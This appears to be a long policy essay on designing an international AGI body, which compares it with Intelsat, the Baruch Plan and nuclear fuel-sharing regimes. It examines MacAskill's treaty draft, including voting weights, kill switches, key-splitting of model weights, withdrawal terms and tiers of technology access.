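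ITSO began arbitration in late 2019, but Intelsat's bankruptcy halted the case before a final ruling. Intelsat then argued that the Public Services Agreement was an executory contract, one under which both sides still have duties to perform. American law lets a bankrupt company reject such contracts, and rejection would have ended both Intelsat's payments to ITSO and its public obligations. Intelsat remained bound by the agreement, but no court settled the legal question. Some member states lent ITSO money to keep it running, and it still owed them in October 2025. The special contract for lifeline customers had lapsed by 2022.

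The Luxembourg company SES completed its purchase of Intelsat in July 2025. When the FCC approved the sale, it confirmed that SES would be bound by the same obligations. Britain had not confirmed this by late October, which mattered because Britain and the United States register the company's orbital positions and radio frequencies. ITSO was still seeking guaranteed funding over several years and money for any future arbitration. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) also proposes financial penalties if the company fails to perform. SES would have to agree to any change in the contract.

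The public obligations have therefore lasted for more than two decades, but the contract has been a poor way to enforce them. Governments have more leverage over the company through the orbital positions and frequencies it needs to operate. An amendment on these took effect in 2017, almost ten years after the members approved it. If the company goes bankrupt or misuses the positions or frequencies, Britain and the United States may authorise only companies that accept public service duties to use them.

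An AI body that later sold its models and data centres to a company would face a similar problem. It could avoid ITSO's financial weakness by giving the supervisor an independent budget before the sale. Taking the assets back would be harder, because the company could keep a copy of the model weights. Governments would need to keep control of something else the company relied on, such as its licence to run large data centres.

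## Who should belong, how should votes be divided, and what would bind the strongest member?

Intelsat's founders negotiated its terms in a small group, then let other states join on those terms. Governments setting up an AI body could do the same, begin with the United States and China, or invite every state at once. Their choice would affect how quickly they agreed, how well they kept secrets, and whether states outside the body accepted its authority or tried to race it.

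### A small group of allies

The main attraction of starting with allies is speed. Intelsat's agreement opened for signature two years after Congress created COMSAT, while the seabed treaty took 15 years from Pardo's speech to its adoption. Allies may also find it easier to keep secrets. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance.

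In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become so powerful that it would in effect govern the world. They therefore want several democracies in charge of it, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strongman or the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to take part in a joint project. The gap is large, but the survey measured citizens' stated opinions, not how their governments would behave with a powerful AI system.

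Such a group would leave out most of humanity. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that going from a single ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. But this comparison treats people as interchangeable. Those outside the coalition would mostly be poorer than those inside, and no government in it would depend on their votes.

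China's absence is a harder problem. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, but think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. They also see little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). An American-led project that excluded China might give it a reason to start.

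Advocates of an allied project would offer outsiders a share of the income, access to models and a promise to respect their sovereignty. That may satisfy a state that could never have built such systems, but China would have to trust a body that might soon be strong enough to ignore its promises.

### The United States and China together

A joint project would directly address the race between the two leading states, and it could make monitoring simpler. Under national limits, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training runs in each country. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that if one body did all the advanced work, inspectors would mainly need to check that nobody else had gathered enough chips to do the same. They also think each state might be more willing to let the other veto training runs hosted by a third party than runs in its own data centres. Hausenloy and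 colleagues mention Singapore as a possible site because it has strong ties to both states.

The two countries already develop fusion technology together through ITER, an experimental reactor in France whose members also include Russia, India and the European Union. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that ITER weights votes by contribution, giving the EU 45 per cent and every other member far less, and requires unanimity for its budget, for amendments and for admitting new members.

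Unlike ITER's reactor, however, advanced AI might give a member a decisive military advantage, so each government would worry that the other was copying the model or quietly taking over the institution. If both had a veto, either could also stop the work during an unrelated dispute, giving a developer elsewhere time to catch up.

The usual reply is to begin with something less sensitive. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail, and they would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing forums. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This is a good case for sharing safety methods, but it doesn't show that the United States and China could jointly own a frontier model. A body founded by both countries would do the most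 to reduce racing, but on present evidence it is also the hardest to set up.

### Every state at once

A body open to all states could claim an authority that no group of allies would have. If its members agreed to stop training large models outside it, each new member would also leave one fewer place for a forbidden project. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries to hesitate to trust richer ones with a monopoly on advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that the founders commit early to letting every state take part.

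Negotiations among all countries tend to be slow, though, and equal votes would probably drive away the United States, as they helped to do at the seabed conference. MacAskill and Hadshar object that equal votes would be undemocratic, because about 100 of the smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Secrets would also be harder to keep if nearly 200 governments could place staff in the project.

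Hausenloy and colleagues answer the secrecy objection by opening membership to every state while limiting the most advanced research to vetted scientists. Weighted votes could meet the American objection, as they do at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has nearly universal membership. But a universal body with restricted access and weighted votes would look much like an allied one that had admitted more members. The remaining difference would be which states took part when the founders set the weights, and that could matter a great deal to a poor country.

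### What a vote is worth

Most international organisations do not weight their members' votes. Forethought's overview, which its author calls a rough research note, cites Blake and Payton's study of 266 organisations. About 45 per cent gave each member an equal vote and decided by majority, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent weighted their votes. Unanimity makes it safe to join but slows decisions. Majority voting is quicker, but states that expect to lose many votes may not join. Weighted voting attracts powerful states at the expense of weaker ones, which may then comply less.

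Organisations with weighted votes often require a larger majority for their most important decisions. This protects small members, but it can also give the largest member a veto. The IMF requires 85 per cent of the votes to amend its rules or change members' quotas, and only the United States has enough votes to block such a decision alone.

An AI body would also have to decide whether voting weights could change. MacAskill and Hadshar want them fixed, because advanced AI might allow very rapid population growth, including growth in digital citizens. If votes followed population, a country could take control by growing its population fastest. But they concede that fixed weights could eventually become badly disproportionate. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that institutions tend to reflect the balance of power when they were created and attract more opposition as that balance shifts.

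### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed draft so far follows the allied model. MacAskill published it in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* in January 2026, with a plain-English treaty in an appendix. He calls it a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. Since first writing it, he has also become more hesitant about such a project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems safe.

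The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill includes the last four for their role in making chips. Taiwan, which manufactures many of the most advanced chips, would not be a founder, because he hopes its absence would make China more willing to join. China and Taiwan could buy equity later, as could other governments and very large companies. The members would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would not train frontier models elsewhere without the body's permission.

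| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later members, which buy in stages | 23% | States only |

MacAskill gives the United States a majority of the votes because he doubts it would join for less. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could run the project from day to day. Major decisions would need two-thirds. In the draft treaty, these include choosing the developer, limiting what values and instructions the AI may follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

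A state would need to provide more than 1 per cent of the investment to get a seat on the board. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well short of that threshold. The Netherlands might also narrowly miss a seat, despite being one of the states with the most leverage over chip production.

MacAskill lists several reasons for the United States to accept any limits. It would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China instead, and he suggests that they form a coalition before approaching Washington. He thinks such threats would be more plausible if American leaders expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity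 or the internet, which he expects would make an international project less likely.

### How the United States could reach two-thirds alone

The two-thirds rule looks like a real limit on the United States, which holds 52 per cent of the equity. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 points to pass a major decision. The other founders hold 15 points between them, so without support from later members it would need almost all of their votes.

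But companies that buy equity get no votes, so every purchase they make raises the American share of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and could make major decisions by itself.

It is also unclear whether the reserved 10 per cent of equity carries votes. The draft says that votes follow equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members that is not extended to non-members in good standing. If the reserved equity carries no votes, the American share of the vote rises further.

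| Does the reserved 10% vote? | Who buys the 23%? | Points with votes | American share | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | States | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Yes | Companies | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| No | States | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| No | Companies | 67 | 77.6% | None |

To bring the United States below two-thirds of the vote, states would have to buy more than one of the 23 points if the reserved equity votes, and more than 11 if it does not.

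The same problem could arise at the start without any company buying a share. Because the body would sell the 23 per cent in stages, at most 77 per cent would have owners before the first sale. Unless unsold shares counted towards the total, the United States could choose the developer and set the limits on the AI's values before anyone else had a say. It could also keep this power for longer by selling to companies first. The order of sales is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so a simple majority would decide it.

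The proposal's summary includes a safeguard that would prevent this. Major decisions would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) as well as two-thirds of the votes, so any four founders could block a decision, however little equity they held. The treaty text in the appendix leaves out this condition.

Suppose companies own the whole 23 per cent, and the United States wants to deploy a model that Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands consider poorly tested. Under the summary's rule, those four countries can stop the deployment. Under the treaty text, the United States can deploy the model even if all eight other founders object. It could also amend the treaty by itself, including the clauses meant to restrain it.

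Restoring the founders' condition would fix this, but it has drawbacks. Four small investors could hold up an urgent decision, and later members would get no similar protection. Even if China bought the entire 23 per cent, it could not block anything alone. Another remedy is to measure the two-thirds against all equity, including non-voting equity. With companies holding 23 per cent, the United States would then need 14.7 of the other 25 voting points. Intelsat's early rule, which required a fixed margin above the largest member's votes, would also work because the threshold rises with that member's share.

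### When one member no longer needs the others

Voting rules restrain the United States only while it would lose more by breaking them than by complying. The political scientist James Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states may both prefer a bargain to a fight, but if one expects to become much stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms later. The other state may then fight while it still has a chance, although both would have done better under a lasting bargain.

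Partners in an AI body would be more likely to withhold money and chips than to go to war, but their reasoning would be similar. They would be paying for a technology that could make the body's strongest member independent of them. Intelsat posed less of a threat because both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that whoever controls the first AGI decides what instructions it follows. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, its controller might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. A government can take over a company that grows too powerful, but a project run by the leading government has no authority above it.

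Rendall and colleagues call these possibilities speculative, with good reason. Progress might be slow, or competitors might catch up. They cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived, and Fearon himself, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But only two of the nine founders, the United States and Britain, have nuclear weapons. A much smaller advantage could also break the agreement, because the United States would only have to conclude that it could manage without its partners' money and chips.

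A partner that expects this has reason to want its benefits early. It might prefer to be paid for its chips now rather than receive a share of profits after AGI. It would also want terms that reduce what the United States could gain by taking over the project.

### Making a takeover less attractive

One term that could bind the United States, the strongest member, would spread the data centres among the founders and leave half the computing power on American territory. Suppose the finished system earns 100 a year, and American equity entitles the United States to 52. If the United States seized the data centres on its territory, the others could switch theirs off. If income then fell in proportion to computing power, the United States would receive 50, slightly less than under the agreement. If all the data centres were in the United States, it could take the full 100.

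Governments could do this with existing technology, but the protection may not last. Half the chips might be enough to train a stronger model or pay for replacing the other half. The United States might also value sole control for military reasons. Spreading the sites would also make the weights easier to steal.

MacAskill would therefore add kill switches that the leaders of all the founding states could use. The draft does not specify whether one leader could act alone. If one could, a mistaken leader or a hacker might stop the whole project, but if several had to agree, they might act too late. He concedes that the United States might refuse such switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version in which each founding state would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only those.

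Remote shutdown of this kind depends on unproven technology, at least for data centres on the territory of the state it is supposed to restrain. American engineers would control the building, power supply and network, and the switch would have to work even if they tried to disable it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that other governments must be able to inspect a shared technical control before they trust it, but what they learn could help them interfere with it.

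They also suggest the simpler option of building the data centres where any major power could destroy them with a conventional strike. That might work for a single site in a small neutral country, but not for the American half of MacAskill's project, where a strike would be an attack on a nuclear power.

The draft's other technical safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and divide control of them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds agreed. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder a different point on the curve.

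If any two holders should be able to recover the number, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x* and the secret is 7, the value of *y* where the line crosses the vertical axis. Three holders might receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them could combine their points to work out the line and find the 7, but a holder with only one point would learn nothing about the secret, because a line through that point can cross the axis anywhere. For nine founders and a threshold of six, the curve would be a polynomial of degree five, which takes at least six points to determine. The secret would be the key that decrypts the weights.

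The mathematics is sound, but splitting the weights protects them only while they are in storage. To run a model normally, a data centre must decrypt its weights, and whoever controls the machines at that moment may be able to copy them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they require much more computation. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible". Splitting the weights also doesn't divide the knowledge of how to train them. The companies he names as possible developers are Anthropic and OpenAI, which are American, and Google DeepMind, which is American-owned. If the United States took over the project, their staff might be able to train a replacement.

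Some researchers are studying whether training runs could require digital keys from several governments. This would let partners stop a dangerous model before it existed and before there were weights to steal. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the idea promising but do not know whether the cryptography can be made to work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project (2025)* recommends that an AGI project plan its response to an internal power grab and set up a team to develop technology for verifying international agreements. Founders could start that work before the body trained anything, but they would be unwise to give up other protection on the assumption that it will succeed.

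### Review dates and withdrawal

MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, and its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. He and Hadshar argue that people would design better institutions after more thought and with help from advanced AI. The review clause needs no new technology, but if AGI gave the United States a decisive advantage, the smaller members could be negotiating up to five years after losing most of their bargaining power.

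Members could also dispute when the five years begin. The draft would let an expert committee decide whether AGI exists, but appointing that committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could probably choose who sits on it. The draft also has no rule for what happens if the talks fail, so the temporary terms might continue, as Intelsat's did.

An earlier review would suit the partners better. It could begin on a set date, or when models passed a test well short of AGI. Under a separate Forethought proposal, the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. Negotiations would then take place while other states might still have something to offer or withhold. But the plan depends on the leading state pausing, and Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement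 would work.

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Intelsat let members leave on three months' notice, and a departing government lost little more than its place in a satellite system. A similar right would be far more valuable to the United States than to the other founders of an AI body, because the United States would leave with half the data centres and probably most of the engineers, while a founder like New Zealand would leave with almost nothing.

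A withdrawal clause could reduce this imbalance by requiring a long notice period, during which the other members would keep their shutdown rights and their shares of the decryption key. It could also require a departing state to return or delete its copies of the weights, though nobody could verify that no copies remained. The partners' most dependable sanction would be to stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment. This would require no new technology, but the chips already installed in American data centres would keep working, so the threat would restrain the United States only while it needed further supplies.

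## What technology should members and non-members receive?

Voting rules and shutdown switches matter most to the founders, but states that join later, or stay outside and keep to the body's limits, will care more about which models they can use and who can withdraw them. If the body provides models through an API, it can stop misuse quickly, but it can also cut off services a state depends on. It loses both powers once it hands over the weights. Governments faced the same problem when they shared nuclear technology, and none of their solutions fully worked.

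### What the body could hand over

| What the body provides | What the recipient can do | Can the body withdraw it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished applications | Use a tool for one job, such as diagnosing crop disease | Yes, if the body runs the tool; an installed copy keeps working without updates | Low, because the tool does little else |
| API access | Build many products on a general model | Yes, at once | Harmful requests that filters miss; imitation |
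| Reserved computing capacity | Run large workloads reliably, or train models | Yes for cloud time; hardly for delivered chips | Forbidden training runs |
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a model to local languages, laws or data | Yes, if the training happens on the body's computers | Training that weakens safeguards |
| Research results and training methods | Build better models, given enough chips, data and staff | No | Rivals catch up |
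| Model weights | Run, alter and copy the model without permission | No | Theft and unrestricted retraining |

Dennis and colleagues suggest that governments start with applications for health care, farming and public services, because a narrow tool has fewer military uses than a general model. But the supplier of a narrow tool decides what it does. Many leading models work best in English. A developer in Nairobi has more reason than one in California to build for local crops or unreliable internet connections.

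API access lets local developers do that work, and the model's owner can adjust the access for each user, for example by limiting how far a developer may change the model's behaviour or by keeping the strongest functions for people it has vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI also reserves some cyber functions for vetted users. Companies chose the recipients in both cases, but under a treaty, states would want to know the criteria in advance.

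Reserved computing capacity protects a recipient from being crowded out when demand is high. The body could own a pool of chips and give each member a share, or pay for time on commercial clouds. Some users would want bare machines that can run anything, while others would prefer a service with the software already installed. Bare machines make it easier to train a model that the body has forbidden. Dennis and colleagues note that cloud companies could classify their customers' workloads to detect such training.

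Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, such as court judgments in Amharic. If the body does this on its own computers, it keeps the weights and can check the examples. It would still have to test the result, because even a little fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

The value of training methods depends on who receives them. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates that the computation to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and that for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. A poor state that received the complete methods for training such a model could not afford to use them. China could, and might learn more from the methods than from a copy of the weights. The order in the table is therefore only a rough guide to what each recipient would gain.

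Recipients of model weights must also guard them against theft. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest staff, but not the spies of a capable state. A ministry receiving its first frontier model would be unlikely to protect it better than AI companies protect theirs.

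Many states would need other help before any of this technology was useful to them. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023. Skilled people also leave, and reportedly only one in five of the AI researchers trained in India was still there in 2022. Offering only API access would therefore favour states that already have networks and engineers.

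### The 1946 plan for an international owner

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee asked five consultants how the world could control the technology. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of three problems: obtaining raw materials, producing enough suitable plutonium or uranium-235, or turning these into a weapon. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. States and companies could carry out non-dangerous activities under licence, including medical research with radioactive tracers.

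The consultants hoped that much of the fuel could be "denatured", or mixed with something to make it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors. They estimated that a state seizing denatured fuel from a licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The licensed reactors would run on material from the dangerous plants, so a state could own a power station and still depend on the Authority for its fuel.

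An AI body could draw a similar line by licensing models from which it had removed dangerous abilities. This safeguard might be weaker than it seems, because further training may restore those abilities. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations three months later, said that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing too. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as the science advanced, and thought that only an agency doing its own development work would know enough to redraw it.

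They also wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations. No international guard could defend a plant against its host country, but if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs. MacAskill's plan to divide data centres among the founders relies on the same balance.

The United States would share its knowledge with other countries in stages. It would first disclose enough for them to judge the plan. The State Department committee thought this disclosure might shorten a five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when it was founded, industrial methods when it was ready to run plants, and bomb designs last. The consultants left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

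In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch said that the United States would stop making atomic bombs, and dispose of its existing ones, only after a system of control and punishment was working. He also insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal report had deliberately avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

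Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons first and consider how to ensure compliance afterwards. A diplomatic cable, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, records that the Soviet draft gave states three months from signature to destroy their stocks.

Either order would have required one side to take the larger risk. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveys and given up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, American scientists would still have known how to make more.

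The veto clause added to the dispute. TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called it "unrealistic". On 30 December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). Gromyko maintained that removing the veto violated the UN Charter. The vote achieved little because the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

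Better sequencing might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies that also attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One of these studies concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. A leading AI state that withheld its best technology until everyone else had accepted inspection would invite the same suspicion.

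### Atoms for Peace and Article IV

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different bargain in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly in December 1953. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity, and nobody would have to disarm first. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 but never received the large stockpile he had described. Most sharing happened through agreements between individual governments, with suppliers providing research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use.

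India's experience shows how sharing nuclear technology can go wrong for both sides. Canada supplied a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India promised to use the reactor peacefully. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but it could not recover the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learned.

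Fuel was easier to withhold. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. A 1978 American law required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, which India refused to do. American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in 1982. India saw this as a supplier changing the terms halfway through a contract. A state relying on an American AI model would run a similar risk.

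The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange of technology for restraint a general rule. Its Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for states that keep their promises not to acquire or spread weapons. It also commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing regions.

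Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology, but it does not specify what a state will receive, from whom or at what price, so a government that cannot find a seller has no specific claim to enforce. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters began to coordinate their controls. They became especially reluctant to sell equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, since both processes can produce bomb material as well as fuel. This restraint was sensible, but it made the promise less valuable to states that wanted to make their own fuel. An AI treaty that promised only "broad access" would leave its members with the same problem, so it should specify what service they will receive, how much of it, and what remedy they have if it is not provided.

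Some AI proposals directly copy the nuclear bargain of technology in return for safeguards. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a plan in which states regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and limit non-participants' access to key inputs. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that met an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Chips fall between fuel and knowledge in how easily a supplier can withdraw them, because it can stop new deliveries but can hardly recall old ones.

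### Eurodif and the fuel bank

A state might try to avoid dependence by buying a share of its supplier. Iran did this in 1975, when it acquired an indirect stake of about 10 per cent in Eurodif, a consortium building a uranium enrichment plant in southern France. It also lent $1 billion for the project and expected about a tenth of the output.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cut back the nuclear programme, stopped its payments and asked for its money back. When it later revived the programme and asked for its share of the uranium, France refused. Under a 1991 settlement between the two governments, France repaid the loan with interest, and Iran kept its indirect shareholding but received no enriched uranium. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

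Iran had broken off the arrangement first, so this was not simply a breach by the supplier. Still, Iran's investment did not enable it to make a plant on French soil deliver fuel, although it eventually recovered its money. A state with 1 per cent of an AI body's equity would have the same weakness if all the body's data centres were in the United States. To secure a service, it would need a separate right to computing time, and preferably some machines outside the host's control.

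Urenco, a consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, lost control of its centrifuge technology in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took designs home. Pakistan used them in its weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to other countries, including Iran. Iran, a shareholder in the rival consortium Eurodif, therefore got no fuel from Eurodif but did obtain enrichment technology that originated at Urenco.

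The IAEA fuel bank was a later attempt to make the supply of reactor fuel dependable without spreading enrichment plants. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million if governments contributed $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and by the end of 2019 it held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to load one large power reactor.

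A state can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must have a comprehensive inspection agreement, and the agency must have found no diversion of its declared material. The agency's director general applies these criteria, so a request does not need a board vote. The buyer pays the market price and does not have to give up enrichment. Several developing states nevertheless feared that guaranteed fuel would become an argument against their right to make their own.

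The fixed criteria are the most useful part for an AI body. The stockpile is harder to copy. Power reactors typically refuel every one to two years, so a government has time to look for another supplier, while an API can stop working within seconds. Low-enriched uranium is also much the same from one supplier to another, but an application may behave differently on a new model, so a hospital using it would have to test it again.

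### What a cut-off would cost

An invented example shows why the choice between API access and weights is difficult. Suppose the newest model is worth 10 units a year to a state, and each version loses 30 per cent of its value each year as better ones appear. Losing API access without a replacement causes disruption equivalent to a loss of 20 units. The table compares three offers over five years.

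| Offer | No cut-off | Cut-off after two years |
|---|---|---|
| API access to the newest model | 50 | 0 |
| One copy of the first year's weights | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| API access, plus a copy that is one year old at the cut-off | 50 | 35.3 |

With API access alone, the state gains 20 in the first two years, then loses all 20 in the disruption. It should prefer the weights to API access only if it thinks a cut-off is more than about 45 per cent likely. The combined offer is better for the state than the weights alone, with or without a cut-off, because an older model can keep essential services running. If models improved more slowly, an old copy would keep more of its value and the advantage of API access would be smaller.

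The supplier has different concerns from the recipient because it bears part of the risk of misuse. Sharing a year-old model would add little danger if people could already download one as good, as they generally could in late 2025. But a body doing the world's most advanced work might have year-old models that were still stronger than anything publicly available, so it would need to test each one before sharing it.

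A duty to hand over the newest weights would probably also fail because the United States would oppose it. Compulsory technology transfer was among the terms that led it to reject the 1982 seabed treaty, and frontier models matter far more to US security than mining equipment did.

### Making withdrawal slower and fairer

The treaty could list the only grounds on which the body may suspend a state. These might include a verified breach of the state's training limits, its government's use of a model in an attack, and its refusal to act against serious misuse on its territory. The list should exclude diplomatic disagreements and the purchase of rival models. The treaty should also treat users separately from their countries. If a criminal in Brazil used the API to write malicious software, the body should block that account immediately, without cutting off Brazilian schools.

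No list can anticipate every danger, so the body would also need an emergency power. The treaty could let it suspend access for 14 days, after which the service would resume unless an independent panel found a permitted ground for suspension. Without automatic resumption, a supplier could prolong the suspension by delaying the panel. No government, including the supplier and the accused, should be able to veto the panel's finding. Powerful states may refuse such a rule, as Baruch's clause showed, and the panel could not switch on servers in a country that ignored its finding.

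Computing capacity in the recipient state would help protect it against losing access. The body could run its models in a data centre there, with the weights encrypted and its own staff in charge. The location would give the host little protection if the body could still turn the machines off remotely, but without a remote shutoff the host might seize the building and try to extract the weights. A compromise would be a digital key that let the installed model run for 12 months after each renewal. A suspended state would then have up to a year to find a replacement.

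Such a key depends on unproven hardware, as do the kill switches in MacAskill's draft. Dennis and colleagues also warn that monitoring built into shared chips could limit a poorer country's freedom to use those chips. The treaty should therefore specify what data the monitors may collect.

Some benefits, such as software repairs, would not need to be recalled. The body could use a new model to find weaknesses in common software and distribute repairs before releasing the model widely. It would be better to share the repairs than the model, which would also help attackers. Non-members should receive the repairs too, since hackers can use an unprotected network in one country to attack another. This head start would protect some states less than others, because attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, and states with few engineers may install it late.

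### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is illustrative, and its time periods are guesses that negotiators would have to test. A non-member in good standing is a state that has not joined the body but observes the body's limits and accepts the necessary checks.

| Technology | Non-member in good standing | Member | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security warnings and software repairs | Same time as members | Before the model's general release | It does not; every other state receives them too |
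| Applications for health, education and farming | Yes | Yes | 12 months' notice |
| API access | Models at least six months old | Newest model that has passed safety tests | Immediately for a user; after review for a state, except in an emergency |
| Reserved computing capacity | Share of a regional pool | Guaranteed share, partly outside the leading state | Six months' notice after review |
| Fine-tuning | On the body's computers, with checks on the training data | The same, with wider permissions for vetted institutions | 14-day suspension, longer only after review |
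| Research results | Published safety research | The same, plus places on research teams | The body cannot recall them |
| Training methods | None | Selected older methods | The body cannot recall them |
| Model weights | None | Tested year-old model, encrypted at an approved site | Key expires 12 months after its last renewal |

If inspectors reported that a member was secretly training a model above the agreed limit, the body could suspend the member's API access and fine-tuning for 14 days while the panel examined the evidence. If the panel confirmed the breach, the suspension would continue, and the body would give notice that it was withdrawing the member's computing capacity and stop renewing the key to its older model. Hospitals could move essential services to that model for up to a year and would still receive software repairs. If the panel found no breach, API access would resume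 without a vote.

This schedule would suit a state that has never trained frontier models better than one that would have to stop training them. Stafford and Trager's model of a race suggests that a serious rival will want to keep its ability to resume training if the leader breaks its word. For China, the body might have to release training methods in stages, each after inspectors had confirmed that both sides were keeping to their limits. The two governments would have to agree on who moved first, which Baruch and Gromyko could not do.

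## Could production limits work for AI?

Non-members in good standing would earn their access by keeping to limits on what they train, so the agreement has to define those limits. Governments have restricted production for four purposes. Exporters of tin, coffee and oil held back supply to support the price. The seabed treaty's nickel ceiling protected mines on land from a new competitor. An AI agreement could similarly cap how fast firms deploy AI in, say, call centres, to give workers time to find other jobs. A limit can also divide a market by reserving some production for certain producers without reducing the total. The fourth purpose is to reduce danger, which is the aim of most proposals for AI.

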